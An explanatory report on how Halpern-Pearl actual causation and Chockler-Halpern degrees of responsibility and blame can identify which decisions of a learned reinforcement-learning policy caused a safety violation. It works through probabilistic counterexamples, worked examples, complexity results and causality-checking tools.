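# Finding which decisions of a learned agent caused a safety violation: Halpern-Pearl causes and Chockler-Halpern responsibility

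## Learned policies, safety properties and counterexamples

Causal analysis of learned agents is the study of which decisions by a trained program caused a failure. It combines formal verification, which checks systems against mathematically precise requirements, with a theory of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001. Hana Chockler and Halpern later added a degree of responsibility, a number that measures how much a cause counts.

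The agents in this report are trained by reinforcement learning. An agent tries out actions and collects rewards and penalties until it has a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. The rule is usually a neural network that takes in numbers describing the current state and outputs a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Schmalz and Jain (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* that such policies come without any safety guarantee. A designer can penalise collisions during training, but a policy can still earn high rewards and crash too often, because a penalty only trades collisions off against progress (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*).

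### Policies, models and runs

Checking a policy requires a model of the world it acts in, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a blood bank that must repeatedly decide how many platelets to order. Platelets expire within about five days. A state records the day of the week, the pending orders and the units in stock by remaining shelf life. An action is an order size, and the randomness comes from patients' demand.

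An MDP leaves the choice of action open. A policy fixes the action in every state, so only the random transitions remain, and the result is the induced Markov chain. Gross's tool, also called COOL-MC, builds this chain step by step. It starts in the initial state, queries the neural network for its action there, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats the query in each of them. It leaves out states the policy never reaches, which saves a great deal of memory.

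A run is one sequence of states the agent visited and actions it took. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

In an invented example, a delivery robot must cross a yard. It can take a long route, which is always safe, or a short one through a loading bay. Its policy picks the short route. The bay then turns out to be icy, busy or dark, and in all three conditions the policy picks full speed over low speed. On ice, the robot slides just as badly at either speed.

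| Condition of the bay | Probability of the condition | Crash probability at full speed | Crash probability at slow speed | Probability of the bad run under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Busy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Dark | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 |

### Safety properties and how a policy fails them

A safety property requires that "something bad never happens" (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). In its simplest form, it rules out bad states, either forever or for a stated number of steps. When chance plays a part, this is often too strict, so the property instead requires that the policy reach a bad state with probability at most p. For instance, the platelet policy runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 2.9%, so it would satisfy a limit of 5% but not a limit of 1%.

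A model checker is a program that calculates such figures from the whole chain, whereas a simulation estimates them from a sample of runs. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation. Every bad state gets the value 1, and every state that cannot lead to a bad state gets 0. The value of any other state is the average of its next states' values, weighted by the probability of moving to each. The model checker finds these values by solving a system of linear equations. For the robot, the value of the starting state is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.14. If the permitted bound is 0.10, the policy breaks the property.

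Model checkers can give the engineer evidence of the failure as a counterexample. A single run that ends in a bad state refutes a plain safety property, but usually not a probabilistic one. The robot's most probable bad run has probability 0.06, and a policy with no other bad run would be well within the bound. The two most probable bad runs together have probability 0.11, so they refute the property.

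*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) credits Tingting Han and Joost-Pieter Katoen with first defining counterexamples for probabilistic systems, in 2007. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) gives a fuller treatment. It calls each run that ends badly a piece of evidence, and defines a probabilistic counterexample as a set of such runs whose total probability exceeds the bound. The robot's three bad runs form a counterexample because their total probability is 0.14, which exceeds the bound of 0.10. A minimal counterexample contains as few runs as possible. Here it consists of the runs with probabilities 0.06 and 0.05, since no other pair exceeds 0.10.

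To find a minimal set, Han and colleagues list the bad runs in decreasing order of probability and stop when their total probability passes the bound. They replace each transition probability with its negative logarithm and treat the result as a length, so multiplying probabilities becomes adding lengths. The most probable bad run is then the shortest path through a graph, and well-known algorithms for finding the next-shortest paths give the next most probable runs in order.

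The sets can get very large. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.01 at every step and otherwise stays in the same state. Its most probable bad run has probability 0.01, the next has slightly less, and it takes eleven runs to exceed a bound of 0.10. Han and colleagues found that the number of runs grew doubly exponentially with the parameters of a protocol by which identical computers in a ring elect a leader.

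### Why a bad run does not locate the fault

A counterexample proves that the policy breaks the property. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, distinguish knowing *that* a system fails from understanding *why*. Understanding why is difficult partly because runs can be long. A run of n steps contains n decisions, and Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, conjecture that only a small subset of them does better than a simple default action would. The counterexample lists every decision, including the harmless ones, and the user must search the list for the cause. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) aim to reduce this work in *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*.

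In the induced Markov chain, each state has only the action that the policy picks there, so a counterexample drawn from the chain can't show whether another action would have helped. Finding that out requires the MDP or some other source of alternative actions.

The last action before a crash is often not the decision that caused it. Rieder and colleagues describe an agent at position 3 with an object ahead of it at position 7. If the agent keeps its speed, it arrives at position 5, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two steps. They call states like this one "dangerous" because every available action carries too high a risk, even though nothing bad has happened yet. The robot on the ice is in the same situation, since its last decision was to go at full speed but going slowly would have been no safer.

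*VESPA* (2026), a method for correcting unsafe policies, finds counterexamples by tracing the recorded actions backwards from violating states to earlier ones. It does not use the violating states themselves because recovery from them is already impossible.

Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Debugging a Policy* that a policy is not to blame for a failure that no policy could have avoided. But avoidability alone does not settle how far back to look for the faulty decision, because a failure may also have been avoidable when the agent made earlier, sensible decisions. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) give the example of a policy that accelerates a car towards a wall. The crash was avoidable just before the car accelerated, but also 27 steps earlier, when the car sensibly turned a corner. They therefore define a fault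 as a decision that can take the agent from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to a state where none could.

This improves on the bare run because it does not count the robot's choice of speed on the ice as a fault, since by then no policy could guarantee safety. Because the bay might be icy, it marks the choice of the short route as a fault in every run, including those in which the bay was only dark and the robot came through undamaged. A fault in this sense depends on where a decision could have led, so finding one does not show that the decision caused a given crash.

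### Which decision, and in which runs?

"Which decision was at fault?" can mean several things, and for the robot the answers differ.

Someone investigating a single crash on the ice wants to know which decision in that run caused it. The choice of route caused this crash, and speed did not contribute.

All the bad runs involve the short route, but full speed also matters when they are considered together. Going slowly would have prevented the crash in the busy and dark runs, which make up 0.08 of the total of 0.14. Pouget and colleagues also consider many runs together, ranking states by how much the policy's decisions there matter.

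An engineer who has to repair the policy may ask instead which part of it to change. If the robot always drove slowly in the bay, its crash probability would drop to 0.06, which satisfies the bound of 0.10. That repair is sufficient, but it does not change the decision that led to the crash on the ice. Gross tested part of the platelet policy in this way, replacing its medium-large orders with smaller ones and having the model checked again. The probabilities of running out of stock and of overfilling the store hardly changed. This result concerns a whole class of orders and does not show whether a particular order led to a particular shortage.

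Even for a single run, the wording of the question matters, because the earliest step at which things went off course may not be the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed runs by agents built on language models, separates the two and calls the second the decisive step.

### From general to actual causation

Philosophers draw a related distinction between general and actual causation. A general claim, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", is about a type of event and helps with prediction. A claim about actual causation is about something that has already happened, for example that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year, or that faulty brakes, rather than the rain or a drunken driver, caused a certain accident. These examples are from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*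 (Halpern, 2015).

A decision's average effect on risk, however accurately measured, does not by itself establish what caused a particular failure. Driving fast through the bay does cause crashes in general, since slowing down reduces the robot's overall crash probability from 0.14 to 0.06, but it did not cause the crash on the ice.

Halpern and Pearl describe a particular case with structural equations, functions that fix the value of each variable in a causal model from the values of others. Two variables will do for the robot. Let R be 1 if it takes the short route and 0 if it takes the long one, and let C be 1 if it crashes and 0 if it does not. A further quantity, U, stands for luck. It is 1 when the ice, the traffic and everything else outside the robot's control are such that the short route at full speed ends in a crash, and 0 otherwise. The equations are:

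R = 1 (the policy picks the short route)

C = R × U (the robot crashes if it takes the short route and its luck is bad)

The value of U is the context, which represents all the outside factors that, together with the equations, determine a run. With U = 1, the first equation gives R = 1 and the second gives C = 1, so the robot crashes. If U = 0 instead, the robot takes the same route but arrives safely.

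An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the equations determine what follows. To find out what would have happened on the long route, we replace the equation for R with R = 0 and leave U at 1, because the question is about this run with its bad luck. The second equation then gives C = 0, so there would have been no crash on the long route.

Intervening on C does not change R. If a bystander had caught the robot in time, that intervention would set C to 0, but R would still be 1 because the equation for R does not depend on C. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign here to an assignment in a programming language, which computes the left-hand side from the right. Their definition of an actual cause builds on such interventions and adds conditions for harder cases, such as a crash that would have happened anyway for another reason.

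The MDP had random transitions. The causal model moves all of this randomness into the context, where U = 1 has probability 0.14, and its equations are deterministic. This follows Halpern and Pearl, whose forest fire example treats the dryness of the wood and the supply of oxygen as outside factors, so that the outcome is fixed once these are given. This causes no problem for the robot, because the long route is always safe. If the long route carried a risk of its own, the MDP would give the size of that risk but would not determine whether the robot would have crashed there on the run when it crashed in the bay.

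The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. The equation for C assumes that the robot drives at full speed. If the model includes speed as a variable, intervening on it prevents the crash when the bay is busy but not when it is icy. Halpern and Pearl accept that causes are relative to a model and count this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause then have to argue over which model represents the situation better.

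Researchers disagree about how to apply these ideas to a learned agent. Some compute causes on a finite model, and others change a decision in a simulator and observe the result. A statistical approach ranks decisions over many runs. Rival measures of responsibility include the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among those who contributed to it. These choices reflect disagreements about how to treat chance, whether the agent's later decisions may be held fixed while an earlier one changes, and whether a finite model is necessary.

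## How a cause is defined and its responsibility measured

Halpern and Pearl build on the but-for test, which the law also uses. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The robot's choice of the short route passes this test. Under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, any single event that passes the test is a cause. However, the test misses some causes.

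### Pre-emption and over-determination

In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw is therefore not a but-for cause, even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one process causes the outcome and stops another that would have done the same.

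The test also fails when an outcome is over-determined, meaning that several things happened and fewer would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would burn down the whole forest, so removing one would not prevent the fire, and under the but-for test neither match is a cause. If the forest burns only when both matches are lit, each match is a but-for cause.

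A policy can easily produce over-determined failures. It applies the same rule at every step, so it may repeat a mistake several times in one run, and correcting only one instance may not prevent the failure.

Halpern and Pearl solve this by running the but-for test under a contingency, with other variables set to chosen values or held fixed. If the second arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the first one's match. Most of the definition concerns which contingencies to allow, because some would wrongly make an event count as a cause. For example, if Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, but Billy's rock never actually touched the bottle.

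### The conditions AC1 to AC3

The definition applies to a causal model M in a context u. The outcome φ is a statement about the model's variables, such as C = 1 for a crash. The suspected cause is X = x, where X may be one variable or several. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means φ is true in the run that M's equations produce from u, and [Y ← y]φ means φ would be true after an intervention that sets Y to y. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬φ means φ is false.

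Halpern and Pearl updated their 2001 definition in the 2005 journal version of *Causes and Explanations*. Under the updated definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if the following conditions hold.

AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.

AC2: There is a way to divide the variables that the equations determine into two sets, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ for X and w for W, such that

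(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z.

AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened. AC2(a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w, which requires that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been different. AC2(b) limits this test by requiring that the outcome still occur when X keeps its actual value, whether all or only part of the contingency is applied, and whichever variables in Z are put back to their actual values. Halpern and Pearl think of Z as the active process that leads from the cause to the outcome. AC3 removes irrelevant detail from the cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the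 fire.

For the arsonists, let W contain only the second match, and set it to "not dropped". The forest then burns exactly when the first arsonist drops his match, so the first match is a cause. The second match is a cause by the same argument.

The bottle needs a more detailed model. With variables only for the two throws and the shattering, Suzy and Billy are in the same position as the arsonists, and both throws come out as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether each rock hits. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit, and BS whether the bottle shatters:

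SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0

Suzy's throw is still a cause, under the contingency that Billy does not throw. To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we try the contingency ST = 0, in which Suzy does not throw. AC2(a) holds, since the bottle survives if neither throws. AC2(b) fails because it requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy does not, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0, but nothing hits the bottle in that case. The other possible contingencies also fail, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

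The 2005 update added the words "every subset W′" to AC2(b) after Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the 2001 version got wrong. Suppose a prisoner dies if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carl loads and shoots his own. Ann loads Bob's gun, Bob does not shoot, and Carl loads and shoots his. The 2001 version of AC2(b) had to hold only for the contingency as a whole. Ann's loading therefore counted as a cause, because the death would have depended on it if Bob had shot and Carl had not. The updated condition must also hold when only Carl's action changes. Bob still does not shoot in that case, and the prisoner survives even though Ann loaded the gun, so her action is not a cause.

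### The 2015 modification

Halpern changed the definition again in 2015. He kept AC1 and AC3 and replaced AC2 with a shorter condition:

AC2(aᵐ): There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and a setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

A contingency may now hold other variables only at their actual values. This makes AC2(b) unnecessary, because if X and everything in the contingency have their actual values, the run unfolds as it did and the outcome occurs.

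The rock-throwing case becomes simpler. Billy's rock did not hit, so we hold BH at 0. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause. Because Suzy's rock hit, nothing we could hold fixed would make the shattering depend on his throw.

The result is different for the arsonists. The second match was lit, and if it is held that way, the fire does not depend on the first. The forest survives only if neither match is lit, so the cause is the conjunction of the two matches, and each match is only part of a cause. Halpern accepts that his "parts of causes" often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. He also sees it as an advantage that the new definition distinguishes cases where one match is enough from cases where both are necessary, since the older versions give the same result for both.

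Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is also a cause under both older ones. The converse is false, as an example by the philosopher Brad Weslake shows. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are at −1. Intuitively, A has nothing to do with the lamp being lit. Under the 2005 version A is still a cause, because if B had been at 1, the lamp would be lit with A at 1 and dark with A at 0. The 2015 version does not permit this change to B, and under it A is not part of any cause.

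### The degree of responsibility

Whether something is a cause is a yes-or-no matter, but responsibility comes in degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of X = x for φ as 0 if X = x is not a cause, and otherwise as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on X. More exactly, k is the smallest number of variables in W that differ from their actual values in any contingency that satisfies AC2.

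Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, each of her voters could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree 1, as every but-for cause does. If she wins 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before one vote decides the outcome, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6. In a larger election won 1001 to 0, the degree is 1/501.

The voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The degrees also don't measure guilt, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives. Chockler and Halpern also note that American courts often reject the idea that one wrongdoer is less responsible because there was another. Still, *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler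 and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which the measure matched, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. A later objection is that the degree depends only on the smallest set of changes and ignores how many other sets would also work.

### An agent that never brakes

Consider an agent that makes three separate decisions about whether to brake and crashes if it brakes fewer than twice. It never brakes. Let B1, B2 and B3 be 1 if it brakes at the corresponding point and 0 if it does not. The decisions are independent, meaning that the equation for each contains none of the others:

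B1 = 0, B2 = 0, B3 = 0

C = 1 if B1 + B2 + B3 < 2, and otherwise 0

If we change B1 to 1, the agent brakes once, which is not enough, and it still crashes. The same holds for B2 and B3, so no single decision is a but-for cause.

Under the 2015 version, B1 = 0 is not a cause either, because changing B1 alone does not prevent the crash, even with the other decisions held at their actual value of 0. Changing B1 and B2 together prevents the crash with nothing else held fixed, so the pair satisfies AC2(aᵐ). The pair is minimal because changing either decision alone is not enough. The pairs B1 with B3 and B2 with B3 are causes for the same reason. All three decisions together are not a cause, since changing two of them is enough.

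Under the 2005 version, each decision is a cause by itself. For B1, the contingency is B2 = 1. The agent then crashes if B1 = 0 and avoids the crash if B1 = 1, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(b) also holds, because when B1 = 0 the agent crashes whether or not B2 changes. The contingency changes one variable, and at least one change is needed, so k = 1 and each missed braking has degree of responsibility 1/2.

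If the agent had braked once, each of its two remaining failures to brake would be a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1. The responsibility of an omission therefore rises when the agent behaves slightly better elsewhere, just as a vote has more responsibility for the result when an election is close.

The formula does not carry over directly to the 2015 version. Chockler and Halpern wrote it for the 2001 version, in which a cause is always a single variable. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues extended it to causes with several variables under the 2005 version, still counting the changed variables in W and giving one score to the whole cause. The 2015 version never changes a variable in W, so k would always be 0. Each pair of missed brakings would then have degree 1, and a single missed braking would have degree 0 because it is only part of a cause.

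A usable degree therefore has to score the parts of causes and count the other members of the cause as the changes. If the smallest cause containing a decision has n variables, k is n − 1 and the degree is 1/n. Each missed braking belongs to a pair and has degree 1/2, as before. In the unanimous election, the smallest causes are groups of six voters, so each voter again has degree 1/6. Halpern's 2015 paper gives no formula for the degree, but it proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the older versions, and the proof moves the other members into the contingency in the same way. So a member of a cause with n variables has a degree of at least 1/n under the older versions. The two methods can still give different degrees, as with switch A of the lamp, which has degree 1/2 under the 2005 version and 0 under the 2015 version.

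Chockler and Halpern count only the variables in W whose values change. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) instead takes k to be the number of variables in the smallest W, including those held at their actual values. In the detailed model, Suzy's throw has degree 1 by the first method, because BH stays at its actual value, and 1/2 by the second. The difference could be large for a learned agent. If a crash depends on an early action only when ten later actions are held at their actual values, the early action has degree 1 by the first method and 1/11 by the second.

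### The degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that the equations and the context are known. An agent usually has to act without knowing them, and Chockler and Halpern define a second quantity for this case. Let K be the set of situations (M, u) that the agent considers possible before acting, with a probability Pr for each. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

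Σ Pr(M, u) × (degree of responsibility of X = x for φ in M with X set to x, in context u),

summed over all situations in K.

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows which of them has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the rest have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

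Degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs are used. A doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous to patients with high blood pressure has degree of blame 0 if we go by what he believed, but it may be high if we go by what he should have known. For a learned policy, the probabilities could come from the MDP or from what the designers knew. A designer who knew the probabilities for the robot's yard would assign the short route a degree of blame of 0.14, since that route has degree of responsibility 1 when U = 1 and 0 otherwise.

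Chockler and Halpern also consider beliefs after the event. Suppose spraying a cornfield with insecticide raises the neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. In their model, 20% of people catch a cold with or without the spray, 10% only with it, and 70% not at all. Joe sprays his field and his neighbour Glenn catches a cold. Glenn must belong to the 20% or the 10%, so the probability that he would not have caught the cold without the spray is 1/3, which is Joe's degree of blame. This result depends on the model's assumption that spraying never prevents a cold.

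### How hard causes are to compute

To decide whether something is a cause, a program may have to search many contingencies. A model with n variables has 2ⁿ sets of variables to consider. Three braking decisions have only 8 subsets, but a hundred have about 10³⁰.

Complexity theory classifies such problems by how their difficulty grows in the worst case. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and in co-NP if it can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Σ₂ᴾ is one level higher, because checking a proposed solution may involve searching through all possible objections. D₁ᴾ combines an NP question with a co-NP question, and D₂ᴾ does the same one level up. A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as any other problem in that class.

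| Version | Deciding whether X = x is a cause | The same for a single variable | Computing the degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | About log n queries to a Σ₂ᴾ solver |
| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | About log n queries to a D₂ᴾ solver, or a Σ₂ᴾ solver for single variables |
| 2015 | D₁ᴾ-complete | NP-complete | No result in Halpern's paper |

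For the 2001 definition, Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the result for causes, and Chockler and Halpern proved the one for the degree of responsibility. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the results for the 2005 definition, and Halpern proved those for the 2015 definition.

The differences in complexity follow from the conditions. Under the 2005 version, a program must find a suitable W, w and x′, then check AC2(b) for every subset of W and Z. This nested search puts the task in Σ₂ᴾ. AC3 adds the opposite task of showing that no smaller cause works, which gives D₂ᴾ. Under the 2015 version, the context fixes the values in W and there is no AC2(b), so a program can check a proposed contingency by solving the equations once.

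If every variable is binary, deciding causes under the 2001 version becomes easier and is NP-complete. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues showed that the 2005 version does not become easier in this case. They compute the degree of responsibility by binary search, checking at each step whether the degree is at least a given number, which is why log n appears in the table. The degree of blame requires such a calculation for every situation the agent considers possible, but the calculations are independent and can run in parallel.

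These are worst-case results, and a given model may be much easier to analyze. When exact answers take too long to compute, one can approximate them, for example with the algorithms in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), whose precision the user can adjust.

### Dependence on the choice of variables

A common objection is that what counts as a cause depends on how the modeller describes the case. In the bottle example, Billy's throw is a cause in the simple model but not in the detailed one.

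The braking example is just as sensitive to the choice of variables. Suppose we replace the three decisions with one variable N, the number of times the agent brakes. The agent crashes if N < 2, and N = 0 is a but-for cause with degree 1. Suppose instead we keep the three decisions and add two variables that describe how the crash happened. Let F be 1 if the agent crashes at full speed, having never braked, and S be 1 if it crashes at reduced speed, having braked once. C is 1 if F or S is 1. In the actual run, F = 1 and S = 0. If we hold S at 0 and change B1 to 1, F becomes 0 because the agent has braked, and there is no crash. A single missed braking is now a cause even under the 2015 version, and because we changed no variable besides B1, its degree under Chockler and Halpern's formula rises from 1/2 to 1.

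Under the older versions, the values a variable may take can also affect what counts as a cause. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only A is a cause. Under the older versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100. For a learned agent, what counts as a cause can therefore depend on which actions were available, including actions that nobody took.

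Halpern and Pearl welcome argument over which model to use, and Halpern adds that if it matters how an outcome came about, the model should contain variables for the mechanism. In Weslake's example, a lamp is controlled by three switches, each with the same three possible positions. The rule could be that the lamp lights when at least two switches are in the same position, or that it lights when some position has no switch in it. These rules always give the same result, but under the second it seems reasonable to call switch A's position a cause. Only extra variables can distinguish the two mechanisms.

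Halpern defends a forest-fire model with the same structure as the braking model that includes F and S. If the modeller adds variables for whether lightning alone, a match alone or both together started the fire, the lightning and the match each become a cause in their own right under the 2015 version. Halpern considers this correct because adding these variables shows that we care how the fire started, and without the lightning it would have started differently. By this reasoning, an engineer who wants to know why the agent crashed at full speed should include F and S, and one who only wants to know why it crashed should leave them out. This advice is sensible, but the engineer must decide which question to ask before computing an answer.

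Halpern's other reply is to add information about what is normal. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concluded that structural equations alone could not capture causation and combined them with a theory of defaults, which describes what usually happens. In a later version by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a contingency counts only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern relies on this for cases where a safeguard protects against a threat that never came and cases where agents react to the suspected cause.

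He also applies it to an example in which an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on. In a model with a variable for each track, flipping the switch counts as a cause of the train's arrival, because if we hold fixed that the train did not use the left track and set the switch to the left, the train never arrives. Halpern rejects this contingency because it is abnormal for a train not to go left when the switch is set to the left. The same argument would exclude the contingency in which our agent brakes once and yet does not crash at reduced speed. Each missed braking would then again be only part of a cause, with degree of responsibility 1/2.

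This argument may exclude too much. Suzy's throw is a cause under the 2015 version only because of an imagined situation in which she does not throw, Billy does, and his rock misses. Chockler and Halpern call this situation somewhat unreasonable, because Billy's aim is supposed to be perfect. Under the older versions, ruling it out lowers Suzy's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, since we can still suppose that Billy does not throw. The 2015 version does not allow that supposition, so Suzy's throw would no longer be a cause. To keep the intuitive verdicts, the modeller has to treat Billy's miss as normal enough to consider and the train's behaviour as too abnormal.

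Rosenberg and Glymour (2018) make a broader criticism of this kind in response to Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*. They argue that the normality conditions undermine the theory's treatment of several of Halpern's own examples, and that without them the theory gives implausible results for simple over-determination. The book devotes one chapter to normality and another to the choice of variables. Halpern thinks one can show at most that a definition is useful, and he does not claim to have proved his own right.

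For a learned agent, some of these choices come with the MDP, which lists the states and available actions. Indexing states and actions by time gives each step its own variables and orders them so that later ones depend only on earlier ones. But whoever built the MDP decided what a state includes and how long a step lasts. If a step is a tenth of a second, one failure to brake becomes a series of identical decisions, and each may have a very small degree of responsibility.

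## The case for computing causes on a finite model

The main argument for computing causes on a finite MDP is that the model lists everything the agent could have done and everything that could have happened next, once someone has decided what a state includes and how long a step lasts. A program can therefore check every alternative instead of a sample. It can prove that a cause contains nothing superfluous, as AC3 requires, or that no cause of a given kind exists. Testing alternatives in a simulator doesn't provide that proof, because even if a thousand of them fail to prevent the crash, an untested one might have prevented it.

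The delivery robot's yard allows only nine plans, few enough to check by hand. The robot can take the long route, or it can take the short one and choose between two speeds in each of three conditions. The long route never leads to a crash. The eight plans for the short route have crash probabilities between 0.06 and 0.14, and the choice of speed on ice does not affect them. Checking every plan therefore proves that no change of speed can reduce the risk on the short route below 0.06, provided the model's probabilities are correct.

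### From marked values to causal events

Verification engineers first used counterfactual tests on correct systems. In a coverage check, they flip one value in one state and see whether the specification still holds. If it does, that value by itself made no difference to the result. Baier and colleagues explain how this check becomes a special case of the Halpern-Pearl definition once the engineer may also flip the value in other states as a contingency.

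Beer and colleagues applied the same idea to failures. When a hardware design breaks its specification, the model checker returns a trace, which is a table of signal values over time, and an engineer has to find the fault in it. Their method marks the values that caused the violation with red dots. For example, if a circuit must never grant access while it is busy, and both signals are on in cycle 40 of a sixty-cycle trace, the method marks only those two values.

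The causal model has one variable for each state-signal pair. A value is a cause if some set of other values can be changed without repairing the trace, but changing this value as well repairs it. Finding the exact set of causes takes a lot of computation, so Beer and colleagues use a polynomial-time approximation. IBM built it into its verification platform RuleBase PE, where dots mark the causes on every counterexample. The method needs only a trace and a specification, so it can also explain traces from a simulator.

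The method needs so little because its variables do not depend on one another. Flipping a signal in cycle 40 changes nothing in cycle 41, so the altered trace may be one the circuit could never produce. For a robot that hits a wall, such a method would mark the positions of the robot and the wall at impact, which the engineer already knew.

Florian Leitner-Fischer and Stefan Leue make this criticism with the example of a railway crossing. A car and a train are on the crossing at the same time, and the method of Beer and colleagues would report exactly that. Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2012), in *Causality Checking for Complex System Models*, look instead for the events that put them there, such as a gate that failed to close. Their alternative worlds are the other runs of the same model. While the model checker explores the state space, their program sorts the runs into good ones, which satisfy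 the safety property, and bad ones. It then applies adapted versions of AC1 to AC3 to each set of events:

- AC1: the events occur in some bad run.
- AC2, first part: there is a good run in which they do not all occur in that order.
- AC2, second part: adding further events to the bad run never makes it good.
- AC3: no smaller set of events meets the other conditions.

If the second part of AC2 fails, then some event would have prevented the accident, and the absence of that event becomes part of the cause. In one run, the gate fails, the car drives onto the crossing and the train arrives. In another run, the same things happen, but the car leaves before the train arrives, so the cause of the accident includes the fact that the car did not leave before the train arrived. Finally, the program tests whether the same events in another order also lead to an accident. If they do, it drops the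 order from the cause.

With breadth-first search, the program can prove that a bad run is minimal. The search produces shorter runs before longer ones, so when the program reaches a bad run, it has already seen every shorter bad run. The new run is minimal if it does not contain all the events of any shorter bad run.

The crossing model has 133 states and 47 bad runs. The program reduced those runs to two causes. Either the gate fails, or it closes when a car is already on the tracks and cannot get off in time. An industrial model of an airbag controller has 155,464 states and 20,300 bad runs in which the airbag goes off without a crash. The program found five causes, including a component fault that is enough by itself to set off the airbag. Plain model checking took about a second and 26 megabytes of memory. Computing the causes as well took 195 seconds and 3.5 gigabytes.

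These results come close to checking every alternative, but the test is weaker than an intervention. Leitner-Fischer and Leue compare the bad run with a good run that already exists in the model, and the two may differ in several events at once. In 2012 they also left a general argument that the method finds all the causes and nothing else for later.

### Causes with probabilities

Probabilistic counterexamples are often too large to read run by run. In *Probabilistic Fault Tree Synthesis using Causality Computation* (2013), Leitner-Fischer and Leue therefore summarise the causes in a fault tree, a diagram engineers already use to show which combinations of faults lead to an accident.

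Leitner-Fischer and Leue's earlier method, developed with Matthias Kuntz, computed the probability of every bad run and then looked for causes. *On the Synergy of Probabilistic Causality Computation and Causality Checking* (2013) first finds the causes without using probabilities, then uses a model checker to calculate the total probability of the runs that belong to each cause. In the railway crossing example, an accident has probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, and runs in which the gate closes on a car already there account for about 85% of it, so an engineer could conclude that a more reliable gate would not help much.

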